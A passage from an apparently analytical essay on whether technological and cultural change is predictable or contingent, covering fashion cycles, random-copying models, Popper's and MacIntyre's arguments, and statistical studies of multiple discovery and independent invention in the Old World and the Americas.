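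The latest study finds a different cycle again, of roughly twenty years. According to Northwestern University's press release *Bell-bottoms today, miniskirts tomorrow* (2026), the mathematician Emma Zajdela and her colleagues measured hemlines, necklines and waistlines in about 37,000 images of women's clothing from 1869 onwards, taken from sewing patterns and runway collections. The examples in the press release are further apart, since more than forty years separate the short dresses of the 1920s from the miniskirts of the late 1960s, although the fairly short skirts of the Second World War fall in between. The cycle also becomes less clear from the 1980s, when very short, mid-length and floor-length dresses were all in fashion together. Readers of Language Log's *Skirt length oscillations* pointed out that skirts before 1900 nearly always reached the ground, so the twenty-year cycle in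 hemlines can hardly be a permanent feature of fashion.

Estimates of 20, 35 and 100 years are hard to reconcile with a single law, even allowing for the different garments and dimensions. But the new study offers a mechanism that Kroeber lacked. In Zajdela's model, designers try to differ from the recent past without making clothes so strange that nobody will wear them. Once short skirts are common, designers lengthen them, and because they react to what has already become common, they keep going until long skirts are common too. Individual decisions alone produce a cycle that nobody planned. Miller (2013), in *Moda feminina*, similarly argues that we can escape the determinism implied by Kroeber's regular curves by bringing back the individuals he left out.

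### Random copying

An even simpler model produces order without anyone preferring one option to another. *Random Drift and Culture Change* (R. Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan, 2004) adapts it from population genetics. The model starts with N people, each of whom has one version of something, such as a first name. At each step, N new people replace them. Each new person copies someone chosen at random from the previous group or, with a small probability μ, invents a version that nobody has used before.

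Suppose that N is 1,000 and μ is 1 per cent. About ten new names appear at each step. If 100 people are called Emma, the expected number at the next step is

(1 − μ) × 100 = 99

but the actual number will usually be somewhere between 80 and 118. If it happens to be 115, the following step starts from 115, so luck accumulates. Most new names soon die out, while a few become very common, although no name is better than any other. If you run the model for long enough, the overall distribution settles into a stable shape, with many rare names and a few extremely popular ones. Which names are popular keeps changing, and someone who knows N and μ exactly still cannot say which of today's rare names will be at the top in fifty steps.

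Bentley, Hahn and Shennan found that American first names, decorations on prehistoric German pottery and technology patents all had distributions of roughly this shape. In 2007 Bentley and other colleagues showed that the model also implies a steady turnover in any list of the most popular items. For about thirty years, between 5 and 6 per cent of the entries on the American album charts changed each month. A record company could have predicted how many new albums would enter the chart, but the model would not have helped it predict which artists' albums they would be.

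This doesn't prove that people copy at random. Many different processes produce a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, so we can't infer much about people's motives from the shape of the distribution. Klimek, Kreuzbauer and Thurner (2019), in *Fashion and art cycles are driven by counter-dominance signals of elite competition*, tested rival explanations on nearly eight million music albums released between 1956 and 2015. From which styles the new ones resembled, they concluded that styles changed when outsiders challenged the dominant ones with something deliberately different, rather than through random copying. Random copying is also more plausible for names than for patents, because a child called Emma will do about as well as one called Anna, while some engines work much better than others.

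The model still helps with the dispute between Kroeber and his critics, because it shows that both could be right. The shape of the distribution doesn't depend on any individual, as Kroeber would have expected. But which name becomes most popular depends on who happened to copy whom, and one couple's early choice can change it.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Allport and Hartman, who criticized Kroeber in 1931, objected more generally to predicting culture. They thought that someone fifty years earlier could have predicted that people would one day fly, because people wanted to and had overcome many other obstacles. But they thought nobody could have predicted what the machine would be like, because describing an invention in enough detail amounts to inventing it, which would make the prediction self-fulfilling.

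Popper turned a similar thought into an argument about the whole of history. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasons as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's targets were writers such as Marx, who claimed to have found the laws of historical development. Most people would accept the first step, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second, for which Popper gives two reasons. One is that if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. The other is a longer argument that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict all of its own future results. It would have to carry out the calculations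 that lead to them, and it would finish no earlier than if it had waited.

This second reason applies even to a machine that follows fixed rules, so someone who believes that technologies arrive in a fixed order can accept everything Popper says.

The argument also proves less about prediction than it appears to, because people can know that they will learn something without knowing what it will be. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, nobody could have written out the human DNA sequence, but the organisers planned to have it in fifteen years and announced its completion in 2003. They could plan because they already knew how to sequence DNA and mainly had to do it faster and more cheaply. Physicists who have forecast commercial fusion power since the 1950s have done much worse, because nobody yet knew how to solve several of the problems involved. Popper's second step is therefore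 strong for discoveries that require a new idea, but quite weak for work that consists of many familiar steps.

The argument also applies mainly to the frontier of knowledge. A society can't predict its own discoveries in detail, but an outsider who already knows more may be able to. An American engineer in 1960 could have described much of the machinery that South Korean factories would install over the next twenty years, because factories in Ohio were already using it.

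Popper accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions, and he limited his conclusion to developments that new knowledge might influence. His argument therefore has little bearing on a forecast of how many people will be over seventy in twenty years, since they have all been born already, but it has a great deal of bearing on a forecast of how their illnesses will be treated.

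### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre gives four reasons why social scientists have failed to find laws with much predictive power. One, which he credits to Popper, is the invention of new concepts. MacIntyre imagines someone in the Old Stone Age who predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, the predictor has to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so has already invented it.

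Another reason is that people cannot predict their own decisions before making them. If I haven't yet chosen between two jobs, I can't predict which I will take or anything that depends on my choice. An observer might know me well enough to do better, but observers also have choices to make, and their predictions about me are uncertain if those choices affect me. This difficulty is most serious for powerful people. The head of a company that dominates its market can hardly predict the market without predicting what the company will do.

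MacIntyre also compares social life to a game in which the players try to predict one another while making themselves hard to predict. A general who believes the enemy expects an attack from the north may attack from the south, but the enemy may anticipate this. Game theorists can analyse such situations if they know the players and the rules, but in real life people often play several games at once and disagree about which one matters.

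The last of the four reasons is accident, the only one that directly implies contingency. For example, William III of England died in 1702 after his horse stumbled, reputedly on a molehill, and no theory of monarchy covers that kind of event.

These limits are real, but each applies to predicting something fairly specific. Generals keep their plans secret, yet anyone can predict that an army of a hundred thousand will need food. MacIntyre agrees, and he also lists four sources of predictability, including the schedules by which people coordinate their lives, statistical regularities, and what we know about cause and effect in nature and society. He thinks we need some predictability to make long-term plans and some unpredictability to keep our lives from being entirely open to other people's control.

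### Possibilities that nobody can list

*No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere* (2012), by Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman, makes a still more radical argument, based on biology. To predict a planet's motion, a physicist first specifies its phase space, the set of all possible combinations of position and momentum. The laws of motion then determine the planet's path through that space. Longo and his colleagues claim that evolution has no fixed phase space, because it keeps creating new kinds of thing that nobody could have listed beforehand.

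Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that helps many fish stay at a given depth and probably evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. The swim bladder made this way of life possible without causing such a creature to evolve, a relationship Longo and his colleagues call enablement. They think nobody could have listed the possibility in advance because a thing has no definite number of uses. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and there is no procedure for completing the list. In 2014 Kauffman and Longo applied the argument to the economy in a paper with Teppo Felin and Roger Koppl.

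Someone might reply that the possibilities can be listed. The number of different technical documents of up to a million characters is finite, so in principle a computer could print them all, including the designs of every machine that anyone will build in the next century. But the list would be far too long to use, and it wouldn't show which designs worked or what people would do with them. A forecaster is in much the same position whether the obstacle is one of principle or only of practice.

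Some laws may still apply, however, because people can count things and measure what they cost without being able to describe them in advance. Nobody can list the books that publishers will bring out next year, for example, but the number of new titles will probably be fairly close to this year's.

### Predicting totals and predicting particulars

Popper, MacIntyre, and Longo and his colleagues show that nobody can describe the content of a new idea before someone has it. The strongest reply to all three arguments is that this doesn't rule out predicting how often new ideas will arrive, what they will cost or how large their combined effect will be. Life insurers depend on the same kind of distinction, since they can't say which customers will die next year but in most years can estimate very closely how many will.

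A total is predictable when it is the sum of many small events that don't all change together. That condition failed in 2020, when a new virus affected nearly everyone at once and deaths in the United Kingdom rose by about a seventh. Totals are also hard to predict when one or a few events make up most of them. The number of war deaths in the twentieth century depended heavily on two wars, so a forecaster in 1900 could not have estimated it without predicting something about those wars. A forecast of the benefits of medical research might have the same problem if most of them came from a few discoveries like penicillin.

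The unit of measurement must also keep its meaning as new things appear. Engineers can measure light in lumens whether it comes from a candle, a carbon filament or a light-emitting diode, so a forecast of the cost of light can still apply after a new lamp is invented. A forecast of the width of skirts is much less useful once most women wear trousers. Kroeber could at least name that possibility, because a few women already wore them. Longo and his colleagues are concerned with changes that nobody can name in advance, which may make a measurement irrelevant without making it wrong. For example, a correct forecast of the number of letters posted in 2020 would have missed most of what had happened to written communication.

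A total can be predictable and still depend on people's choices. The number of people killed on a country's roads tends to change gradually from year to year, and statisticians can forecast it without knowing who will crash. Yet governments have reduced it by requiring seat belts and prosecuting drunk drivers. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend was assuming that legislators would not change the rules.

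### Technologies and needs that change together

Most of these arguments assume that new technologies will keep coming. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, asked when that would happen in a simulated society. Their computer model has two strings of ones and zeros. One string, T, represents the society's technologies. The other, S, which they call the search space, represents its needs, problems and goals. The more closely the strings match, the more effective the technology, and a longer string counts as more complex.

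The match is a number E between 0 and 1. To calculate it, they count the smallest number of digits that one would have to insert, delete or change to turn one string into the other, divide by the length of the longer string, and subtract the result from 1. The society's resources are then

R = (length of S) × E − (length of T) × (1 − E)

If T is 1011 and S is 1111, one digit differs, so E is 0.75 and R is 3 − 1 = 2. If the society corrects that digit, E rises to 1 and R to 4. After that, it can become richer only by taking on new needs, which lengthens S, and then finding technologies to match. The more resources a society has, the more changes it tries in each generation.

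Each proposed change randomly removes, flips or adds a digit, with equal probability. The society always adopts a change that improves the match, and adopts any other change with a probability of 1 − η for technologies and 1 − λ for needs. When η is close to 0, it adopts almost any change to its technologies, while at 0.95 it adopts all the helpful ones and one in twenty of the others. Winters and Charbonneau varied η and λ and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, starting with strings of two digits and a reserve of 100 units of resources. A run ended when the society used up its reserve, survived for 10,000 generations or reached a length of 10,000 digits.

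About 98 per cent of the runs ended because the society ran out of resources. When chance dominated both strings, every society collapsed because its technologies no longer matched its needs. Strong selection on both (0.99 for each) gave the longest average survival, about 3,060 generations, but most of these societies got stuck with strings of around eleven digits. Their technologies already suited their needs, so nearly any change made things worse. The share of runs that lasted the full 10,000 generations was highest, at about 11 per cent, when selection was set to 0.95 for technologies and 0.80 for needs. Sustained growth required enough selection to keep the technologies useful and enough chance to disrupt a good match between technologies and needs. Growth often accelerated once it began, because richer societies could try more changes.

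Winters and Charbonneau conclude that chance alone cannot explain open-ended growth. This limits what random copying can explain, but it doesn't refute Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, because an unfashionable name does a society far less harm than an irrigation system that doesn't work. Winters and Charbonneau also describe open-ended growth as historically contingent, which is right at least in the model, where societies with the same settings and equally short strings had very different outcomes. Luck mattered most at the beginning, because one bad change does proportionally more damage to a short string than to a long one.

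The 98 per cent figure is an average over all the settings that Winters and Charbonneau tried, including hopeless ones, and it depends on a formula for resources that they did not fit to historical data. It therefore doesn't estimate how often real societies stagnate. Even "directed" change in the model starts with random proposals and rejects most of those that fail to help, whereas engineers usually have some idea of what might work before they try it. The model is open-ended only in the sense that the strings can get longer. Anyone can list all the strings of a given length, so the model contains nothing like the unforeseeable new uses that interest Longo and his colleagues. Each run also contains only one society, so societies cannot copy each other's inventions or make the same invention independently.

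## Counts of inventions made more than once

Heilbroner, Kelly and Kroeber all cited inventions that several people had made independently, and drew much the same conclusion. Gray's telephone filing reached the American patent office only a few hours after Bell's on 14 February 1876, so Gray could have replaced Bell as the telephone's inventor. If most inventions are like the telephone, individual inventors make little difference to which technologies appear.

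Examples alone don't tell us how common repeated invention is, because people who collect multiples (inventions or discoveries made independently more than once) rarely collect singletons (those made only once), and inventions that nobody made can't be collected at all. The collector also has to decide when two inventions are the same. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* mentions the integrated circuit, for which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both sought patents in 1959. Kilby joined the parts of his circuit with fine gold wires, while Noyce laid metal connections directly onto a flat piece of silicon, and manufacturers followed Noyce. Without Noyce, there would still have been integrated circuits, but it might have been some years before factories could make them cheaply.

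### The lists of Ogburn and Thomas and of Merton

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. For example, four astronomers discovered sunspots at about the same time, soon after the telescope became available. According to the website Heleo, Ogburn and Thomas thought that further research could extend the list considerably.

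The sociologist Robert Merton extended it in 1961. His collection had 264 multiples, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, 17 involved four, 6 involved five and 11 involved six or more. An article by Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), gives the total as 261, which leaves out the three cases with seven or more discoverers. Merton was amused that the idea of multiples was itself a multiple. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) names Thomas Macaulay, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among the many people who had noticed the pattern.

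Merton's main claim was that singletons were the exceptions that needed explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. On this view, most singletons are discoveries that others would also have made if someone had not published first. One of Merton's arguments, which the historian John Hedley Brooke considers fairly plausible, is that scientists would have little reason to worry so much about priority if they had no rivals.

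The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that, according to surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all were invented simultaneously or nearly simultaneously. He adds that the few exceptions often began with an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

A discovery made by only one person, a singleton, can't count against Merton's hypothesis, because Merton can say that others would have made it later. To test the hypothesis, we need discoveries that stayed secret, so that later scientists could not read about them. Merton had a good example in Henry Cavendish, who left much of his work unpublished. Cavendish found the law of force between electric charges in the early 1770s, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb found it again in 1785. Cavendish also found what we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827. So others did make the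 same discoveries, but about a dozen years later in one case and 46 years later in the other.

Merton was more careful about inevitability than many people who cite him. In the 1963 paper he wrote that a discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody had identified very well. We usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so we don't know how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. He warned that if a government funded only one team per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable".

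Merton also thought that additional discoverers of the same thing were useful, because a discovery has to reach other scientists, and a second or third announcement makes it more likely that they will notice. Mendel's single announcement, for example, was not enough. Merton thought great scientists mattered because each made discoveries that would otherwise have taken a considerable number of less talented people. In his view those people would eventually have made all of them, so losing a genius might delay many discoveries without preventing any.

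### The discoveries that nobody made

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that a list like Merton's could arise by chance. He imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded men who each reach up for one at random. Some apples are grabbed by one man, some by two or three, and many stay on the tree.

The number of men who grasp a given apple follows, very nearly, a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen when each is unlikely but there are many opportunities. If the average number of successful attempts per invention is μ, the probability that exactly k people make it is

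P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

With μ = 1, the probability that nobody makes a particular invention is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. The probability that exactly one person makes it is also 37 per cent, which leaves 26 per cent for two or more. Price compared these figures with Merton's collection, and for a thousand possible inventions the match is remarkably close:

| Independent discoverers | Expected in 1,000 if μ = 1 | Merton's collection |
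|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not collected |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

A world that produced Merton's 264 multiples could therefore also have produced 368 singletons, and another 368 possible inventions might never have been made. Anyone who saw only the multiples would think invention was inevitable, even though more than a third of the possible inventions never appeared.

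If Merton were right that nearly everything is in principle a multiple, μ would have to be much higher. With a mean of 5, fewer than 1 per cent of inventions would never be made and only about 3 per cent would be made only once. There would also be five triples for every three pairs, because the ratio of triples to pairs in a Poisson distribution is μ/3. But Merton found more than three pairs for every triple, which implies a μ slightly below 1. The psychologist Dean Simonton, who examined the Poisson model in several papers from 1978 onwards, also found means not far from 1. He argued that multiples did not prove that the times had made a discovery inevitable, because chance alone would produce them.

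Merton's idea of discoveries cut short is a good reply to this, because the lists include only people who finished before they heard that somebody else had succeeded. If more people would have finished without that news, the true mean is higher than the lists imply, and the share of missing inventions is below 37 per cent.

The model also assumes that every invention has the same prospects, and dropping that assumption has the opposite effect. Suppose that half of all possible inventions have a mean of 0.1 and the other half a mean of 1.9. The overall mean is still 1, and the share of multiples rises only from 26 to 29 per cent. But the share that nobody makes rises from 37 to 53 per cent, because most of the inventions with the lower mean never appear. The 37 per cent therefore does not measure how much the world has missed. Price's and Simonton's argument shows that a long list of multiples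 is compatible with a great many missing inventions, but we cannot work out how many there are from a list of successes.

### Li, Lin and Wu's forty million papers

The Poisson model fails badly only in the last row of the table, where it predicts about one invention with six or more discoverers and Merton counted eleven. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess in a much larger dataset. They started from over 40 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2020, and used citations to find multiples without reading the papers.

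Their measure, the D-index, compares a paper with the earlier work it cites. Let Nᵢ be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

If 80 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 100 cite only the older work, D is (80 − 20)/200 = 0.3. A score near 1 means that scientists cite the new paper and have almost stopped citing the older work. Most papers score close to zero because they cite something far more famous than themselves.

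One reference usually receives a large share of all citations to a paper's references, about 40 per cent on average in a sample of a thousand papers. Li and colleagues therefore take a high D as a sign that the paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. They selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, grouped those with the same most-cited reference, and treated each group as a multiple discovery, since its papers had all displaced the same earlier work. The group sizes had a long tail, with far more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. The collections of Merton and Simonton, and a set of 880 cases from a database of protein structures, had the same shape.

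This is good evidence against a Poisson distribution with one mean for everything, but much weaker evidence that the grouped papers made the same discovery. To check that displacement happens within a single line of research, Li and colleagues assigned papers to 292 fields. Among the 2 per cent of papers with the highest D, 62 per cent shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5 per cent expected by chance. But this check compares each paper with the older work, not with the other papers in its group, and two papers may replace the same classic while answering different questions. For example, one of the displaced papers they list is a 1947 study of cosmic-ray particles by Cesare Lattes and colleagues. If two later teams each discovered a different new particle and cited that study above all, the method would count their papers as one discovery made twice. Even papers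 in the same field may report different discoveries, since a field as broad as molecular biology contains thousands of them.

Another difficulty is that discoveries counted as multiples may not be independent. Li and colleagues give the structure of DNA as an example, with James Watson and Francis Crick on one side and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling on the other, both displacing a wrong model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray results, and Franklin and Gosling knew of the Watson–Crick model by the time their own paper appeared in the same issue of *Nature*. Franklin may well have been close to the answer, but citation counts can't establish that. The other main example is much better, since Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached equivalent results in logic by different methods in 1936.

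Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, and that funding and institutions influence how and when they happen. The long tail doesn't support the claim of inevitability. We would expect such a tail if a few problems attracted many people and most attracted hardly anyone, and the example with means of 0.1 and 1.9 shows that more discoveries are missed in that case than when all have equal prospects. Li and colleagues' data, like Merton's, contain only discoveries that somebody made.

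### How often somebody else finds the same thing

Estimating the rate of repeated invention requires a whole population of ideas, including those that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to find such a population.

The oldest is a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who questioned 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology in the spring of 1966. Sixty-three per cent said that another scientist had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 16 per cent said it had happened more than once. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that these projects were halfway through on average, so he doubles this to a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. That is compatible with the 63 per cent figure, since a scientist who ran that risk on forty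 projects would have a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and normally deposit each finished structure in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see, without relying on anyone's memory, when two teams had been working on the same or a closely related protein. This happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Deciding what counts as the same discovery is also largely not a problem with proteins, because researchers can measure how similar two of them are.

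Deryc Painter and colleagues identified 3,488 technical terms that first appeared in evolutionary medicine papers between 2007 and 2011 and appeared again in a later year. Of these, 197 (5.6 per cent) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks the true rate is probably closer to 2 or 3 per cent.

Michaël Bikard searched biomedical papers for pairs that other scientists habitually cite together in the same brackets, and found 10,927 likely "twins" in a database of over 29 million papers. Clancy doesn't treat this as a rate, because the method can detect twins only if both have enough citations and the text of the papers citing them is available.

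The rate for patents is far lower. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held an "interference" to decide who had invented it first. Ina Ganguli and colleagues collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years. Even if every dispute concerned a genuine multiple, the rate would be only 0.02 per cent.

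Scientists are probably not a hundred times more likely than inventors to repeat each other's work. A patent interference requires two people to pursue the same claim through a legal process, and many inventors who learn that they are late probably give up before that. Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge that several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery, and journals sometimes print their papers side by side, but credit for inventions isn't shared this way. Inventors who lose a patent race often have little reason to leave a record, unlike scientists, who can still publish after losing a race.

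Clancy also worked out an upper estimate from rejected applications. About 14 per cent of a large sample of American patents later served as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new. At most 57 per cent of such rejections seem to have ended the application, so perhaps 8 per cent of patented inventions had a second inventor within the following decade. Clancy doesn't rely much on this figure, because it leaves out people who searched the records and abandoned their idea, and includes people who had seen the original and tried to patent something too similar.

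### Twenty years without the discoverer

A rate of simultaneous discovery is only a step towards the question that matters for contingency, which is how long the world would have waited if the discoverer had dropped the idea. Clancy makes the connection with a simple calculation. Suppose that a project takes a year and that the chance of somebody else publishing the result in that year is p. If p stays the same every year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is

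(1 − p)²⁰

The chance that nobody else has found the idea after 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent, for p = 2 per cent, and 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent, for p = 3 per cent. So if someone abandons a typical idea, it will probably still be missing two decades later. If the 2 or 3 per cent risk covers a whole two-year project, that chance rises to between 74 and 82 per cent.

This result is almost the opposite of what Merton expected. It depends on the chance staying constant, which Clancy doubts. As neighbouring discoveries accumulate, an idea may become easier to find, or scientists may lose interest in the area and never come back to it.

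It also treats all ideas alike, although there is good evidence that more important ideas attract more people. Hill and Stein used information available before a project began, such as whether a protein occurs in humans, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. The most promising proteins attracted many more teams, and the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Structures that more than one team solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom found that widely cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race. Valuable patents also block later applications more often than other patents do.

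Clancy therefore tries a yearly chance of 10 per cent for an important idea, which leaves a 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, chance that it is still missing after 20 years. An idea has an even chance of appearing within about 27 years at 2.5 per cent a year, and in under seven at 10 per cent. The 10 per cent is an assumption, because the evidence shows that important ideas attract more competition but not how much more. The 12 per cent therefore illustrates how strongly the answer depends on p.

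He concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is fairly robust but the positions of the branches and twigs are not. The most fragile ideas are those whose importance was not apparent beforehand. Nobody in 1928 was racing Alexander Fleming to study the mould that had contaminated one of his dishes, and a team in Oxford did not turn penicillin into a usable drug until more than a decade after he published. This agrees with Lemley's remark about singletons and accidents, but it makes such discoveries harder to dismiss, because a few accidental ones may matter more than thousands of predictable ones.

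### How long inventions wait

Potter measured how long 166 inventions took to appear after they first became possible, using the AI model Claude to help judge when that was. Because that date is debatable, he used two for each invention. According to (Roughly) Daily, 64 per cent of the inventions appeared within 50 years of one date and 90 per cent within 50 years of the other, and the delays were shorter after 1900.

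Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) takes this as reassuring evidence that most useful technologies arrive quite quickly once they become possible. Its example is the aeroplane, which needed an engine powerful enough for its weight. The claim is probably right for the aeroplane, since the Wright brothers flew within a few decades of the first practical petrol engines.

Fifty years is short only relative to the whole history of technology. If an invention had the same chance of appearing in every year after it became possible, 64 per cent within 50 years would imply a chance of about 2 per cent a year, and 90 per cent would imply about 4.5 per cent. Both rates are much closer to Clancy's figure for ordinary scientific papers than to the 10 per cent he tried for important ideas. At those rates, between two-fifths and two-thirds of inventions would still be missing after 20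 years. The real chance is unlikely to be constant, and if many inventions came almost at once while a few took centuries, fewer would be missing after 20 years. Even so, a forecaster who knows only that an invention has become possible knows rather little about whether it will arrive in the next decade.

Potter's study also probably understates the waits, because it covers only inventions that somebody eventually made. An invention that became possible in 1980 can be on such a list today only if it took less than 46 years. This would make recent waits look shorter even if the true waits had not changed, though the growing number of engineers and laboratories probably did shorten them. Anyone who estimates when an invention became possible, whether a person or a language model, also already knows when it appeared.

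Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, points out in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* that nobody will make an invention if there is no market for it, even if it is technically possible. A long delay before an invention appears may therefore mean that people overlooked a good idea, or that they had no use for it yet.

The American physicist Charles Townes developed the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and was the forerunner of the laser, at almost the same time as Nikolay Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov did in the Soviet Union. (Roughly) Daily cites the historian Joan Bromberg's observation that the maser's scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before Townes combined them. Wartime radar probably explains the timing, because it had left many physicists with microwave equipment and the skill to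 use it. Without that work on radar, both teams might have developed the maser much later.

An invention may not depend on either of its two inventors and still depend on circumstances they shared. Bell and Gray both came to the telephone while trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted to do. Gray's filing therefore cannot show whether a country without a large telegraph industry would have had a telephone in 1876. Scientists can also choose different topics when they lose contact with each other, as happened when the First World War divided them. Finding out what people would invent from different starting points requires looking at groups that had much less in common than Bell and Gray.

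## Societies that developed apart and experiments that rerun history

Bell and Gray read about the same experiments and hoped to sell to the same telegraph companies. It would be more revealing to compare the results of several groups that started from a similar position and were kept apart. Oceans separated whole societies for thousands of years, wars and closed borders have separated scientists, and experimenters can separate people or bacteria on purpose.

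If separate groups end up with the same technology, the accidents and personal decisions within each group probably had little effect on that outcome. Different results are harder to interpret, because the groups may have started with different resources. Similar results can also mislead if something outside affected every group at once. For example, people on several continents began farming within a few thousand years of one another, soon after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. They had no contact, but they shared a warmer and steadier climate.

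### The Old World and the Americas

People reached the Americas from Asia at least 15,000 years ago, and rising seas later flooded the land bridge. The Americas then had very little contact with the rest of the world until 1492. Norse sailors spent a few years in Newfoundland around AD 1000, and Polynesians probably reached South America about two centuries later, but neither seems to have brought any important technology.

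The two halves of the world nevertheless came to have a lot in common. Farmers in southern Mexico were growing maize about 9,000 years ago, a couple of thousand years after people in the Middle East began to grow wheat and barley. Teotihuacan, in central Mexico, had perhaps 100,000 inhabitants by AD 400. The Maya had a full writing system, and the Inca governed millions of people with roads, censuses and labour taxes. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztec capital in 1519, he found markets, aqueducts and officials that a Spaniard could recognise. The AI company Mechanize relies on this comparison in an essay about automation.

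But nobody in the Americas smelted iron or used wheeled vehicles before Europeans arrived. Andean smiths made bronze, and the Inuit hammered tools from meteorites. Potters in Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, so they understood the wheel and axle. Kelly adds in *Progression of the Inevitable* that archaeologists have found no potter's wheels or rotating millstones.

The usual explanation is that Mexico had no animal strong enough to pull a cart, and that llamas can carry only light loads. This accounts for the missing carts but not for the missing potter's wheels or wheelbarrows, which need no animals. But European builders also seem to have managed without wheelbarrows until about the thirteenth century, more than 4,000 years after Europeans began using carts. A useful device can evidently go unmade for a very long time, even among people who know about wheels.

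Kelly reasonably treats the missing wheel as evidence that the Americas developed independently, because visitors who brought other Old World inventions would surely have brought the wheel too. But the wheel's absence is also evidence against the "universal path" he thinks technology follows.

Andean smiths may have needed more time to develop iron smelting. They had been making bronze for only about a thousand years when the Spanish arrived, whereas in the Middle East roughly two thousand years passed between the first bronze and the widespread use of iron. Because of the conquest, we can't tell whether Andean smiths would eventually have smelted iron.

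As with the electric lamp, the answer also depends on how broadly one describes each invention:

| Broad description | In both? | Narrower description | In both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Yes | Ploughs pulled by animals | Old World only |
| Writing | Yes | An alphabet | Old World only |
| Metalworking | Yes | Iron smelting | Old World only |
| Wheels | Yes | Wheeled transport | Old World only |
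| Written numbers | Yes | A symbol for zero | Yes |

The alphabet may have been invented only once. Nearly all the alphabets in use today descend from one that speakers of a Semitic language devised in or near Egypt almost 4,000 years ago. Zero is the exception in the table because it is quite specific, yet the Babylonians and the Maya both had a symbol for it. Anyone who writes numbers by position needs some way to mark an empty place.

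### Lists of parallels and the order of inventions

The archaeologist John Rowe listed 60 features that the ancient Mediterranean and the Andes shared, including reed boats, bronze mirrors with handles, and counting boards. He was arguing against colleagues who attributed such similarities to ocean voyages. The list works well for that purpose, but it can't show how similar the two regions were overall, because Rowe did not count the features that only one of them had.

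Even small details occasionally recur. Kelly describes how blowgun hunters in both the Amazon and Southeast Asia pad the dart to fit the tube, hold the tube with both hands near the mouth, and move its far end in small circles, shooting as it crosses the target. He usually thinks details could have turned out differently, but there are few good ways to shoot a blowgun, because air escapes past a dart that is too thin and a long tube wobbles even in steady hands.

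Kelly's most systematic evidence is that inventions appeared in a similar order in different regions. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Twenty-two of the innovations also appeared in the Americas, and the correlation for all four regions was 0.85.

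Like Merton's list, Troeng's catalogue includes only innovations that had recurred. The correlations are also less impressive than they look. Suppose that the 53 innovations fall into k equally large stages, and that the stages come in the same order everywhere but the innovations within each stage come in a completely random order. The average rank correlation between two regions would then be about

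1 − 1/k²

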